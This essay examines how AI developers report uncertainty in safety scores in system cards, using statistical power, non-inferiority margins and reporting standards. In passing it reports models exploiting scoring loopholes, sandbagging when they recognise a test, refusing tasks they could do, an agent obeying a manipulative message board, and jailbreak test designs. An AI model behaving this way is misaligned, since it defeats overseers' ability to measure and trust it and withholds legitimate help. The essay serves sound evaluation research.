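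Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism. It doesn't say whether any of these drops exceeded its margin. If all three were significant at the usual level, chance would be a poor explanation, because three or more false regressions among 16 independent areas would occur less than 1% of the time. But if "worse" only means a lower score, readers learn very little from the three drops, because an unchanged model would score lower in about half of the 16 areas.

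Chance alone could also produce fairly large drops. Suppose Anthropic runs 120 conversations, the number it uses for elections, in each of 16 areas, and both models behave appropriately 88% of the time in every area. The standard error of each difference is then 4.2 points, and the three largest drops would average about 7, 5 and 4 points from chance alone. These figures assume the conversations are independent, and repeated scenarios would make the chance drops larger.

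For violent extremism, Anthropic provides some evidence besides the score. Its policy experts read the conversations and found Mythos 5.1 slightly more likely to adopt an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. They also saw the model relax limits it had already set. A recurring pattern like this is harder to attribute to chance than a lower percentage, though it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said the experts didn't know which model they were reading.

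A strict correction widens the margins, which prevents false alarms but also makes real regressions easier to miss. In safety testing, missing a regression on biological weapons could matter far more than spending an afternoon investigating a false one. It therefore makes sense to be strict about claimed improvements but to treat a possible regression as a reason for another test. Running new prompts in the three suspicious areas would provide much better evidence than arguing about the threshold, because the second test has only three comparisons, all chosen before anyone saw the new results.

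Being able to choose the comparison model gives a developer more chances to report a favourable result. The September tables usually show four older models or configurations. Anthropic gives the size of the drop in Fable 5.1's overall harmless response rate relative to Opus 5, but compares Fable 5.1's conversations with those of Mythos 5. On computer use, it describes Mythos 5.1 as comparable to two models and below a third. There may be a good reason for each choice, but a reader who always compares a model with its direct predecessor doesn't have to guess whether there is.

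### Why the largest changes tend to shrink

A measured change is the sum of a real change and noise. The changes that attract attention are usually the largest, and these are more likely to include noise in the same direction as the real change. Repeating these comparisons on new prompts will therefore usually give smaller differences.

Requiring statistical significance makes this worse in small tests. The difference in child safety conversations has a standard error of about 4 points, so only a gap of at least 7.8 points is significant. If the true drop were 2 points, only about 8% of tests would produce a significant result. Those results would average nearly 10 points in size, almost five times the true drop, and about one in 11 would show an improvement instead. In a test this small, any significant change must exaggerate the true change unless the true change is also very large.

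This problem is much smaller for precise tests. The drop in the main harmless response rate from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 is more than four times its standard error. A true drop of that size would almost always be significant, so selection can inflate the estimate only a little. If the "±" were a standard error, the drop would be only 2.2 standard errors and the risk of exaggeration would be much greater.

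Opus 5's gain on malicious computer use lies between these cases. It exceeds the noise even under the most cautious calculation above, but the score of 93.75% is well above the four other Claude results (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1), which all lie between 81.7% and 85.7%. The highest of five scores is more likely to have been raised by chance than lowered, so Opus 5 would probably do a little worse on 112 new tasks. A lower Opus 5 score would also shrink the apparent regression in Mythos 5.1, which is already borderline.

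Low scores tend to rise for the same reason. Mythos 5 scored 54% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, the lowest of the five scores in the September table, and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Some rise was likely even if the new model was no better. A developer who changes a model because of a bad score and gets a better score on the next test may be crediting the change with an improvement that came from chance.

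Selection can also occur in the choice of prompts, before anyone runs the new model. OpenAI, for example, has benchmarks made up of cases that its earlier models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 3% of all requests, their failures are unrelated, and each always responds to a given request in the same way. If testers collect only requests that the older model fails, it will fail all of them, while the new model will fail about 3%. The new model will look far safer, with a narrow interval around the difference.

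Real benchmarks are less extreme. Answers vary from run to run, so when OpenAI retests an older model, it will pass some prompts it once failed. Retesting removes this luck, but the prompts still concentrate on the older model's particular weaknesses. The improvement from one model to the next may therefore be larger on these benchmarks than in average traffic.

The same concern applies to the test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users of earlier models flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol in these conversations. Astra may well be more accurate, but users could not flag the errors that only Astra makes.

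A similar question applies to some of OpenAI's newer alignment tests. One exposes an agent to a simulated message board that encourages it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to elicit the misbehaviour, but doesn't say which model it used for the revisions. If it used Sol, the final test is the version that most often made Sol misbehave, and revising it as persistently against Astra might have produced a version that made Astra misbehave too.

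For its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. This is a strength of the design because it tests whether Astra has merely learned to resist one attacker's style. But the comparison with older models is uneven because the attacks targeted those models. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of attacks developed against each model and report how well both models resist each set.

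## What does "no significant regression" establish?

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model generally handled harmful image prompts better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its regression on hate "is not statistically significant". OpenAI also writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations. Readers will probably take both statements to mean that nothing got worse. The scores are in tables, but the text doesn't state how far the hate score fell or how many prompts either test used. Without the number of prompts, readers can't tell how much these statements should reassure them.

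A test may find no significant difference because the two models are equally safe, or because it was too small to show that one of them is less safe. A developer who tested each model on ten prompts would almost never find a significant regression, even if training had made the new model less safe.

"On par" is even vaguer. OpenAI may mean every safety test in the card or only the tests in that chapter. If it means every test, "on par" has to include both the fall on hate and a fall in the average safety score for cybersecurity chats from 0.983 to 0.970, where 1 is perfect.

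### What a small test can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is there. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. If two models have true harmless response rates of p₁ and p₂, and their results are independent, each model needs about this many prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

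The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection to 80%. Without the 0.84, the test would miss a real change about half the time, because chance would push the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it.

For a fall from 99% to 98%, the formula gives

2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 prompts per model

A drop in a safety score from 99% to 98% doubles the failure rate. With 300 prompts per model, the size of Anthropic's single-request election test, the drop would be statistically significant only about one time in six. The other five times, the developer could truthfully report no significant regression.

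The table shows the smallest fall that tests of different sizes can detect with 80% power. The first row is approximate because the formula is unreliable with so few failures.

| Prompts per model | If the old model scores 99% | If the old model scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fall to 90% | Fall to 75% |
| 300 | Fall to 95% | Fall to 82% |
| 1,000 | Fall to 97.3% | Fall to 86% |
| 2,300 | Fall to 98% | Fall to 87% |
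| 10,000 | Fall to 98.6% | Fall to 89% |

With 300 prompts, a model that used to score 99% has to fail about five times as often before the test reliably detects the change. The right-hand column may be closer to OpenAI's challenging prompts.

OpenAI's labelled intervals for static jailbreaks are the only clue to the size of its safety tests. Their widths imply about 370 prompts in each category. If the test on hateful images were that size and Sol's true rate were 99%, it would fail to detect a drop to 96% about a quarter of the time.

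Comparing the models prompt by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new model fails on every prompt the old one failed on, plus some others, about 800 prompts are enough to detect the fall from 99% to 98%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the number stays at about 2,300. OpenAI doesn't say which kind of comparison it used.

### How medicine tests for "no worse"

Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an existing one and only has to work about as well. If a trial with no significant difference were enough for approval, a company could succeed by running a small, sloppy trial. Regulators therefore require the company to choose a margin in advance, the largest acceptable loss of benefit, and then show that any real loss is smaller.

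In a non-inferiority test, the whole 95% interval for the difference (new minus old) must lie above the negative of the margin, so the test limits only how much worse the new drug can be. An equivalence test limits the difference in both directions. Regulators use equivalence tests for generic drugs, where the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's must usually lie between 80% and 125%. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

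Suppose a developer decides that a fall of up to 1 point in the harmless response rate is acceptable. The old model scores 99% and the new one about 98.7%. The conclusion depends on the size of the test:

| Prompts per model | Harmless answers, old and new | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Significant fall? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 297 and 296 | −2.1 to +1.4 | No | Not established |
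| 3,000 | 2,970 and 2,961 | −0.84 to +0.24 | No | Yes |
| 30,000 | 29,700 and 29,610 | −0.47 to −0.13 | Yes | Yes |

With 300 prompts, the developer can report no significant regression even though the new model could be two points worse. With 3,000, the interval excludes a fall of one point. With 30,000, the regression is statistically significant, but smaller than the developer said it would accept.

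Anthropic's September card contains enough information for the same calculation. The table below compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, again treating each "±" as a 95% margin of error. The last column gives the margin a developer would have had to accept for the new model to pass.

| Test | Change (points) | 95% interval | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, website | −0.01 | −0.12 to +0.10 | 0.12 |
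| Disordered eating, website | −0.21 | −0.64 to +0.22 | 0.64 |
| Election conversations, no system prompt | −3 | −10 to +4 | 10 |
| Child safety conversations, no system prompt | −5 | −13 to +3 | 13 |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, no system prompt | +6 | −14 to +26 | 14 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the results differ widely in how large a fall they can rule out. On the website, Anthropic can exclude a fall in the harmless response rate of more than about an eighth of a percentage point. In the child safety conversations, it can exclude only a fall of more than 13 points, and few people would accept a margin that wide. The election interval should probably be wider too, because those conversations come from only 12 scenarios.

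A developer that doesn't want to choose a margin could still report the bottom of the interval. "We can rule out a fall of more than 13 points" is as accurate as "within the margin of error" and gives readers a better idea of what the test established.

An equivalence test would have suited OpenAI's launch of dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, because OpenAI was checking that its safeguards performed similarly in dots and in its Codex software. The safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in the baseline setup. Both percentages are possible with as few as 40 requests in each setup, and the 90% interval for the difference would then run from about −10 to +15 points. The two percentages alone therefore don't establish similarity, though a larger test could have.

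Unlike an ordinary significance test, a non-inferiority test can become easier to pass when the measurements are bad. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, a rise in failures from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%. A developer can guard against this by including a model it knows is less safe. Anthropic and OpenAI already make "helpful-only" versions of their models without the usual safety training. If a harm test can't distinguish such a version from the finished model, it can't show that two finished models are equally safe.

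### Who should set the margin?

Choosing a margin means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable, which isn't a statistical question. Even a margin of 1 point allows failures to double if the old model scores 99%. That might be tolerable for rude jokes, but not for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon.

One reasonable rule is to allow the same extra expected harm in every category. The margin for each category would then depend on how often people make that kind of request and how much damage a typical failure does. If two kinds of request are equally common but failures on one do 100 times as much damage, the margin for the more damaging kind should be 100 times narrower. Nobody can measure severity that precisely, but basing margins on even a rough ranking would be better than using the same margin for every category.

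Narrower margins require many more prompts. If both models have a true rate of 99%, showing non-inferiority with 80% power takes about 1,600 prompts per model for a 1-point margin and about 155,000 for a 0.1-point margin. For the most severe harms, it may be more practical to set a maximum failure rate for the whole product, including its safeguards, than to compare each model with the previous one.

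Persistent attackers are another reason to set narrow margins. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2% per attempt, the chance is 87%.

Small losses can also add up over several releases. With a 1-point margin, five models in a row could each be slightly worse than the last and still pass, for a total loss of up to five points. Medical statisticians call this "biocreep". Developers release new models every month or two, so they would need to compare each one with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

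Developers have an incentive to choose wide margins, especially once they have seen the results. For severe harms, outside experts should therefore help choose them, such as clinicians for self-harm or child protection specialists for grooming. OpenAI has done something similar for dangerous capabilities, setting provisional thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 external experts. It acknowledged that choosing the thresholds was difficult, but choosing a margin for refusals wouldn't obviously be harder.

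OpenAI's wording sometimes implies a margin below which a regression doesn't matter. For example, after retesting Astra on older jailbreaks, OpenAI reported "no material regressions" but didn't say how large a regression would have to be to count as material.

### Do developers blame noise more often for bad results?

In the appendix on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, OpenAI writes that Luna scored higher than its predecessor on five of six tests for users under 18, and that its regression on the sixth, self-harm, is not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't report whether any of the five gains is significant. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, a model would score higher on at least five of six about 11% of the time.

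The table counts the passages that cite statistical noise or small samples to play down a difference between models. It covers OpenAI's whole card, including the appendices, and the summary and harmful-request chapter of Anthropic's September card.

| Card | Plays down a fall | Plays down a gain | Both, or direction not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (part) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

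Five of OpenAI's passages are about falls in scores. Two of these concern image prompts, and the others concern extremism, sexual content involving minors, and self-harm among users under 18. Two passages are about gains in tests of how easily a monitor can detect Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI read the transcripts from these tests and concluded that some of Astra's higher scores weren't meaningful, in one case because the older model's lower score was due to two missed detections.

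Anthropic's "within error bars" remark on factual accuracy is its only passage solely about a fall in score. Its remark about the margin of error in child safety conversations covers both a fall without a system prompt and a gain on the website.

In total, six falls and two gains got this treatment, which fits the suspicion that developers look harder for excuses when a score drops. But if falls and gains were equally likely to get it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The imbalance is therefore not statistically significant, though eight cases are also far too few to show that developers treat good and bad results alike.

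Another reader might also get a different count by treating a passage about several image tests as several instances. A fairer measure would take every score change within its margin of error and compare how often developers mention noise for falls and for gains, but OpenAI mostly doesn't publish the margins this requires.

Both developers also report some regressions without attributing them to noise. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's lower harmless response rate, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refuses benign biology questions slightly more often than Sol. The rate doubled, from 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra.

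Developers can report small gains without saying whether they are statistically significant. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model circumvented a restriction in 0.00% of runs, down from 0.29% for the older model. The 0.29% could be a single case in about 345 runs. For the difference to be significant under a standard exact test, the older model would need at least six cases and the new model none. At a rate of 0.29%, six cases would take more than 2,000 runs. Anthropic likewise reports that Fable 5.1 has the lowest over-refusal rate without a system prompt, although its rate is only 0.01 points lower than Fable 5's.

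### Can other evidence make up for a weak test?

Developers can reply that no release depends on a single test. Anthropic uses outside evaluators' findings in its launch decisions and has policy experts read the test conversations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on the "totality of the evidence" when it judged that GPT-6 Sol and Luna were below the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Both companies also run their main harm tests without their products' safeguards, so a product could be equally safe even if its model did slightly worse on them.

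Combining tests helps detect a broad regression. Suppose a developer tests 16 policy areas with 300 prompts each, and the harmless response rate falls from 99% to 98% in all of them. Each test alone will probably miss the change, but a pooled test of all 4,800 prompts will detect it about 98% of the time. If the same fall occurs in only one area, the pooled rate drops by 0.06 percentage points, and the pooled test has almost no chance of detecting it. Real regressions can be concentrated in one area, as Fable 5.1's was in requests about illegal substances.

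Expert review can find problems that scores miss. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but Anthropic's experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic changed the website's system prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problem. Reviewers are less useful for detecting a change in how often a rare failure occurs. Someone who reads 50 conversations has a 61% chance of seeing no failures if the rate is 1%, and a 36% chance if it is 2%.

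Monitoring covers far more conversations than any test, but it often detects harm only after it has begun. OpenAI warns that its misalignment monitor may miss bad behaviour or intervene too late, and wrote at Astra's launch that such monitoring "cannot replace alignment". Safeguards can also weaken together. For example, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

The reply therefore defends a release decision well, but not the claim that a particular score didn't get worse. A developer could test that claim after launch by randomly assigning similar users to the old and new models. If each model received a million harmful requests and failed on about 1% of them, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.03 percentage points, assuming the requests were independent. But if the new model were worse, its users would bear the harm while the developer collected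 the data.

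## What do critics and standard-setters ask developers to report, and how do developers respond?

Critics of system cards complain that safety scores lack uncertainty intervals, so readers can't tell a real change from noise. They also complain that even a precisely measured score may not support what the developer concludes from it. Better statistics would fix the first problem but do little about the second. Several groups have written reporting standards, but developers can ignore them, and neither European nor Californian rules require developers to report an interval with the rate of harmless responses.

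### The missing intervals

In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, a March 2025 post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, an economist complained that system cards generally still lacked uncertainty intervals. The economist found the omission most alarming in tests for extreme and unlikely risks, such as a model gaining autonomy. The post argues from examples and doesn't count how many cards had intervals.

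The economist had asked the statistician Andrew Gelman for an opinion, and Gelman was more cautious. He didn't know enough about AI evaluations to explain why they omit uncertainty, and he imagined that some do report it. His general advice was to repeat a computation from different starting points, which gives an approximate lower bound on its random error. He thought researchers need to model how they collected the data to learn more than that.

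An OpenAI employee replied on Gelman's blog that the company does measure error bars internally. The employee blamed their absence from published results on bad historical convention, laziness and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience, but also raised the real problem that the sample size can be ambiguous. If a test has 150 questions and a model answers each one ten times, the sample size could be 1,500 answers or 150 questions. For a score of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 points with a sample size of 1,500 and could be as wide as ±6.4 points with 150.

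This ambiguity is a good reason to explain an interval rather than omit it. Readers who see only the 80% have to guess at the interval themselves, with less information than the developer has. If OpenAI already calculates error bars for its own use, publishing them would require little more than a footnote on the method.

The employee also pointed out that all the answers come from one trained model. If OpenAI repeated the training, the second model might be somewhat safer or less safe, and no number of test questions would reveal this. This variation matters for claims about a training method, but much less for a system card, because everyone who uses the product gets the model that OpenAI tested.

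The figure Arawjo cites, that 16% of benchmark papers include a statistical test, comes from *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review led by Andrew Bean of Oxford. For the review, 29 experts read papers that introduced or used AI benchmarks. It covers academic papers, so it can't show how often companies omit intervals from their cards, but it suggests that developers who omit them are following common practice in their field.

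The March 2025 complaint is now partly out of date. Anthropic prints a "±" beside most of its harm and refusal scores, and OpenAI gives labelled intervals for one group of jailbreak tests. Critics could still object to undefined symbols, missing test sizes and scores without intervals.

### Precise scores and unsupported claims

Other critics raise a problem that even perfect intervals would not fix. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that companies mostly hide their elicitation, the methods they use to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind, for example, reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

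If 0.15 was the chance of success on a single attempt, and attempts were independent, about eight attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 0.72. An interval around 0.15 would have shown how precisely DeepMind had measured single attempts, but not that people who can try repeatedly and keep the best result would succeed almost five times as often.

This criticism concerns tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring and a developer can get one by not trying very hard to elicit them. Refusal tests have a similar weakness. The rate of harmless responses can look high because the testers used unimaginative prompts, and an interval calculated from those prompts would still be narrow.

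The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, raises a different objection to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. The card doesn't describe a rule for when to stop, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic implicitly followed one, training until a snapshot passed enough tests and then releasing it. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, whether or not it is safe, so passing them is weak evidence of safety.

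Chance alone can produce a version of this problem. Suppose a developer has 20 equally safe snapshots, each with a true harmless response rate of 97%, and tests each one on 300 prompts. If failures are independent across snapshots, the best of the 20 will have about four failures on average, a score of 98.7%. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from 97.4% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Testing the final model once on a new set of prompts would remove the bias from picking the best score. It would also show whether training had taught the model to pass the original tests in particular.

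In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was expressing personal views, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra therefore considers it premature to ask outside auditors to check such claims, and argues that companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

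Cotra gives three reasons for publishing safety evidence. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because social and legal barriers make it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the companies have less to gain from fast development and might weigh speed against safety differently. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra concedes that complete openness isn't possible. For example, METR published the methodology of its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code.

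Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the issue to three questions about what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. Batalis asks for the same care with safety tests, noting that in biology, a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol can't necessarily help someone whose experiment has failed.

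Intervals help with only part of this. To find out whether the prompts in a refusal test resemble the requests that lead to harm, a developer needs data about real use or help from people who know how such harm happens.

### What the reporting standards ask for

The Canadian government makes the clearest demand for intervals. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED) proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". The paper addresses everyone who evaluates AI, including developers. It belongs to a series by members of an international network of public institutes that work on AI measurement.

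ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. These limits come from the Wilson formula, while the usual formula would give 76% to 90%. ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87 and concludes that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

Overlap is an unreliable test, as the comparison of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 showed, but ISED's conclusion is correct here because a hundred questions are too few to distinguish models four points apart. Even in the most favourable case, where the second model gets everything right that the first did plus four more questions, chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

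Besides an interval, ISED asks evaluators to report the version of any model that graded the answers, the instructions it followed, and how much people checked its work. It also asks them to describe how they built the set of prompts, which settings they used, and any relationship with the developer. ISED considers its advice consistent with NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmarks from the US standards institute, and with the network's best practices for automated evaluations.

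Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, focus on whether readers can compare results from different sources. They built a system that collects published results and flags missing information, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside group had reported comparable results, the outside group supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

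Their system displays four kinds of warning sign, which concern reproducibility, completeness, the source of a result, and comparability with other results. None measures sampling error, so a score from 50 prompts and a score from 50,000 could get the same marks on all four if their documentation was equally good.

Earlier standards failed because developers already write system cards, and few will fill in another long form by hand. Reuel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with software that takes the information from existing sources. This makes the system easy to adopt, but if a developer didn't publish its test size, the software can only point out the omission.

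*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks for reports of who carried out an evaluation, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. A developer could include these details in its system card. The paper refers readers to other guides for technical details, such as how to report a benchmark, so audit cards would complement uncertainty intervals without replacing them.

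They also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine items, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25), and lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). OpenAI's o1 card averaged 0.89 and Anthropic's Claude 3 card 0.78. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report could get full marks for the item on outside review by stating that there was none and justifying its absence.

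*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a fourth standard, STREAM, which has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to score reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to score three reports published before the standard existed. STREAM's first version covers only tests of chemical and biological abilities, so a developer could meet every criterion and still report its over-refusal rate without any measure of uncertainty.

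The table lists these proposals alongside OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026).

| Proposal | Intended for | Requests relevant to uncertainty | Covers everyday refusal scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISED | All evaluators, including developers | Confidence intervals for almost all tests; human checks on automated graders | Yes |
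| Reuel and colleagues | Published benchmark results | Settings needed to repeat a test; differences between sources | Yes, if the test is a benchmark with public results |
| Staufer and colleagues | Audits and system cards | Assumptions and limitations; technical details left to other guides | Yes |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Developers' model reports | Enough detail for outsiders to judge a test's quality | No |
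| OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Number of attempts; checks for invalid results; no interval or test size in the closing list | Only as tests of safeguards |

If a developer followed only one of these, ISED's would be the best choice because it is the only one that combines an explicit request for intervals with questions about the grader, the prompts and the settings. Its main weakness is that it allows almost any kind of interval. A developer could comply by reporting an interval like the ±6 on Anthropic's election conversations, which does not account for ten conversations coming from each scenario.

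### What the law requires

Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and companies' own safety policies, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. The two sets of rules that Anthropic mentions in its cards give more guidance on reporting than most, but little on everyday safety scores.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Signatories agree to test for these risks with scientific rigour and to allow for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

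Signatories send their full report to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore receive a careful account of uncertainty that never appears in the system card. Most of the scores discussed so far, such as those for disordered eating, political even-handedness and over-refusal, would usually fall outside the chapter's scope.

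Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They may do this in the system card, and the law doesn't prescribe any statistics. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

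The same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might risk violating it by reporting "no regression" on a biological weapons test that it knew was far too small to detect one. The same claim about hateful images would be just as uninformative, but it would be hard to describe as a statement about catastrophic risk.

Companies have also made promises that go beyond these laws. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories of a White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This could improve checks on safety claims, but a pledge to involve auditors doesn't commit a company to publishing margins of error.

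### Developers' advice and their own cards

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that such a claim is only as sound as the test behind it.

If "safer" means only "scored better", uncertainty matters more, because every claim that a model is safer is then a claim about the difference between two scores. A developer that makes this claim should be able to say how large the difference is and how large a difference chance could produce.

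Anthropic's own summaries do this unevenly. In its September summary for Claude Opus 5.5, the company describes a slightly lower result on election integrity as within the margin of error. In the same paragraph, it reports that the model improved in conversations about biological weapons and regressed in those about surveillance and influence operations, but doesn't say whether any of these changes exceeded the margin of error. Following the recommendations would mean giving that information for all four results.

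The recommendations appeared four days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's later cards will be a fairer test of whether it follows them. In the older cards, Anthropic already follows some good practices, though not for every score. It has policy experts read conversations, and it sometimes re-runs every model in a comparison after changing a test.

In criteria for good evaluations connected with its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic also asks other researchers to calibrate graders against human experts and report how often the two agree. It suggests that they consider grading with a language model other than the ones they are testing, and that they read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

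These requests are sensible, and a system card could meet them with one extra line per test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Anthropic's malicious coding test in June. It comes from the same family as Opus 4.8, the model being tested, and may share some of its blind spots. When Opus 4.8's refusal rate fell by almost six points in July, an agreement rate for each version of the test would have helped readers tell whether the grading had changed.

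OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, focuses on how a score can be wrong. A model may exploit a loophole in the scoring, refuse tasks it could have done, have seen the answers in training, or deliberately do badly because it recognises that it is being tested. Some tasks are also broken. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for each problem and state how confirmed cases affected the result.

These errors can be large. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited loopholes in some of its successful attempts. Without those attempts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a series of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%.

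OpenAI's closing list of details to report includes the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget and the checks on validity. It omits the number of tasks and any measure of sampling error. An outside evaluator could therefore follow the whole list and report a 95% success rate without disclosing that it came from 20 tasks, where the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it isn't trying to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment or a model's tendency to misbehave, which many safety scores measure.

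The playbook says that anyone who claims one system outperforms another should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. OpenAI praises METR for re-evaluating models after changing its testing software, because readers could then be confident that a difference in scores came from the models.

OpenAI's own card doesn't clearly meet this standard. OpenAI compares Astra and Sol under Gray Swan's attacks without making clear whether both models had equivalent safeguards, which an outside evaluator following the playbook would have to report. Anthropic would also have to do more to meet the standard, since it reprints many older scores after what it calls "routine evaluation updates".

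### Are there good reasons to leave intervals out?

Developers could argue, with strong evidence, that sampling error is their least serious problem. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had published results for the same metric, the scores diverged by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. An interval around any one of those scores would probably have given readers too much confidence in it. DeepMind's recalculated score and METR's revised estimate show the same thing.

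But a developer has to calculate sampling error to know that it is small. Anthropic's margins range from a few tenths of a point on its main harmless response rate to 14 points on conversations about suicide and self-harm. A reader who sees both scores without margins would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

An interval is useful even when developers choose difficult prompts on purpose, though they could cite that choice as another reason to omit it. OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic, but an interval around them would describe the rate on other prompts that are difficult in the same way. Readers need this to judge whether a new model would still do better if the testers had written different questions.

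NIST's other 2026 document on this subject, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can have very different margins of error. For the model in the earlier example that always fails the same nine of 300 prompts, the first has no margin of error, while the second has one of about two percentage points either way. A developer can report either accuracy as long as it tells readers which one it is.

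The most serious objection to reporting intervals is that they make weak scores look scientific. A flawed grader can produce a wrong score with a narrow interval, and many readers will assume the interval covers all the uncertainty. Developers can reduce this risk by reporting the grader's error rate next to the interval and stating which sources of error the interval leaves out. Removing the interval doesn't help, because 97% on its own looks more certain than 97% ± 2%.

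A related argument is that the science isn't ready. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus on how to test for particular dangers. That caution is reasonable for questions such as how to measure loss of control, but not for the confidence interval on a simple pass rate, which statisticians have known how to calculate for about a century.

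Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Since October it has been giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

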